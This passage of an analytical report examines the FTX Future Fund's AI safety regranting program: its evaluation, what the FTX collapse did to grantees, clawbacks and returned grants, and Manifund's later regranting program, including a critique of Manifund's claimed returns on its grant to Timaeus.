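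Some of regranting's effect may not show up in the grant totals. One regrantor told the Fund that the role's main value had been encouraging people to start projects, even when a different funder suited them better.

Future Fund staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, so any influence the program had on AI safety came from a minority of them.

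The 80% figure is compatible with the finding that staff had not known about most of the projects, because staff could approve of a project they had never come across themselves. The 80% is also a share of dollars, while the other finding counts grants. The 11 largest regrants made up about three quarters of the money and the 110 smallest about 6%, so staff could have disliked every one of those small grants and still have been happy with 80% of the spending. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the students and career changers, who are the most plausible examples of regrantors shaping the field. Both findings also cover regrants in every area, not just AI.

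Neither finding shows whether someone else would have paid. The LTFF was open to applications throughout 2022 and funded half of those that it didn't reject at first glance. It took a median of 29 days to respond, while the Future Fund usually approved regrants within three. Regrants therefore probably gave some individual researchers more money, or gave it sooner, than other funders would have. Regrantors may have made a bigger difference when they approached people who had never thought of applying for a grant.

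The Future Fund also evaluated its own regranting program before most of the projects had produced anything. It reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but this excludes the time of the regrantors, whom it also paid. It planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in October, and a standard way of estimating cost-effectiveness. FTX collapsed the next month, and the Fund does not seem to have published either.

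### The collapse and the search for replacement money

When Beckstead and colleagues resigned in November 2022, they wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarized a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities had not received promised money, while others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to. At least 20 researchers at such universities had been awarded more than $100,000 each. The summary does not separate AI safety from other subjects, or regrants from other grants.

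Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, was also cutting back. A day before the resignation announcement, Karnofsky (2022) said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the organization was pausing most new commitments in AI risk and its other long-term areas. He expected the pause to last about a month, with exceptions for urgent requests that looked especially strong. Open Philanthropy also planned to raise its standards because more projects would be competing for its money and its assets had fallen.

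A commenter called Jakob thought Open Philanthropy should instead spend more for a year or so. He argued that the stranded projects had already started and that people Open Philanthropy trusted had vetted them. James Ozden replied that FTX had vetted them when money was plentiful, so many might not deserve funding now that it was scarce. He preferred grants of about three months to help people move on. It is hard to say which argument fits the AI safety regrants better, because the Fund's staff had reviewed them less closely than its other grants, but a regrantor who knew the field had picked each one.

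The quickest help came from Nonlinear, an organization in the effective altruism movement, which offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each in bridge funding. Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) wrote in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* that the money was their own and other donors', not FTX's. For someone with a grant like Thomas Kwa's, that amount would have covered less than a month.

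In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy then invited applications from affected grantees who worked in its long-term focus areas, including AI risk. People who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of continuity, but warned that it might turn down a sizable fraction of applicants. Five months later, a reader asked how many grants had resulted and got no reply. The Inverse Scaling Prize is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy replacing an AI safety regrant.

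Money remained tight after the pause ended in January 2023. The LTFF had raised its standards, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new ones would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. By July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, enough for about one month. People whom regrants had drawn into AI safety in the summer of 2022 were soon looking for a second grant when grants were much harder to get.

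### Returned grants and clawbacks

Grantees who had already been paid faced the risk of a clawback, in which FTX's bankruptcy estate could demand the money back. American law makes this easiest for payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, a period that began in mid-August 2022 for FTX. The estate could also pursue older payments, but with more difficulty. The Future Fund had awarded all the AI safety regrants on its public list by late July, though it may have paid some of them later.

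*FTX examiner report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes findings that the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers decided not to pursue the smallest donations because the costs would probably exceed the amount recovered. But the post's author knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. Five of the six individual AI safety regrants on the public list were under $50,000.

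The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, voluntarily returned its FTX grant. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* that the decision was fairly easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters. It set the money aside and had paid it to the FTX estate by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. There is no evidence that ARC's grant was a regrant.

Elizabeth, the freelance researcher, received regrants, though not for AI safety. She had about $6,000 left and emailed the FTX estate for months trying to return it. Nobody answered, so she decided to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity.

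The estate's deadline for suing grantees in the United States passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post by a forum user called Molly. A letter demanding repayment did not extend the deadline. By 2026, most recipients of AI safety regrants should therefore be safe from such suits, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand commented that other countries may allow more time (six years in his case), but doubted that the estate would pursue a small grant abroad.

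White reports in *Not just one bad apple* that the estate filed more than 30 lawsuits within a few days that November. Several were against political groups and nonprofits. It is unclear whether any were against a recipient of an AI safety regrant.

### Manifund as a later test

Manifund's regranting program came closest to repeating the Future Fund's model. It kept the individual budgets and light staff review, but made the regrantors' names and reasons public. The program launched in 2023 with about $2 million for 14 regrantors, most of it from one anonymous donor. Anyone could post a project on Manifund's website and ask for money, and other donors could add to a regrantor's budget. As at the Future Fund, some of the money was slow to move, and a Manifund founder admitted that grantmaking had started more slowly than expected.

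Twenty-two regrantors had given about $5.1 million to 201 projects by June 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. That is roughly what the Future Fund awarded to Ought alone. In the latest funding cycle, regrantors used nearly all of their $2.1 million, although two gave only $100 each.

Manifund tries to avoid paying for things that larger funders would have covered. In its announcement of that cycle, Manifund (2025) encouraged small, fast grants to people whom Open Philanthropy was unlikely to know about. It thought large funders should usually already know about an organization that had raised more than $1 million. Regrantors do not always follow this advice. Four of them gave Lightcone a total of $135,000, though it had received $2 million in a staff-led grant from the Future Fund in 2022. Two of the four said that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources.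 If that is right, their grants may have made more difference than the size of the organization suggests.

Manifund's openness also makes its weaker grants easier to find. Soon after joining Manifund, Richardson (2025) reviewed the program in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and picked out three grants that seemed a poor fit. Dan Hendrycks had given $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. He objected that the project had been running for only a couple of weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund's team, had given $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark that Richardson worried might speed up AI development. Adam Gleave had given $100,000 to SaferAI, which Richardson thought might be growing too fast. Gleave defended the grant partly on the grounds that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

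Manifund's favorite success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In 2023, four regrantors gave its founders about $143,000, their first research funding. Most of it came from Evan Hubinger, who had mentored one of the founders, Jesse Hoogland. In 2026, Timaeus merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

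Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants like startup investments. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's regranting budget of $5.2 million to date.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The 20% is a guess, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant is conditional on hiring and computing needs. If you count only the other $108 million, the same calculation gives just under $5.2 million, and the regrants no longer pay back the whole budget.

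More importantly, the 53-fold return counts later funding that Timaeus might have raised without Manifund's support. Richardson thought it probably would have. Hoogland gave Manifund more credit, saying its public support had played a significant part in attracting other funders. Both thought the support had let the team start months earlier, which is a real benefit but much harder to quantify than later fundraising.

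Manifund (2026) also uses these results in its appeal for $2 million to $5 million, presenting Timaeus and several other projects as proof that regranting works. Manifund hand-picked these examples from 331 grants, and one of them, Apollo Research, already had $2 million from other funders when the regrantors contributed. Even if every example is as good as Manifund believes, they are weak evidence about the Future Fund's regrants, which different people made with much larger budgets when money was easier to get.

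Manifund's records show part of what happened to two recipients of those earlier regrants. Apart Research was still running in 2025 but urgently needed money, and four Manifund regrantors gave it about $115,000. Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate when he got his regrant, was making grants at Longview by 2025 and also became a Manifund regrantor. He might have stayed in the field without the regrant, since he was already working on AI safety when he got it.
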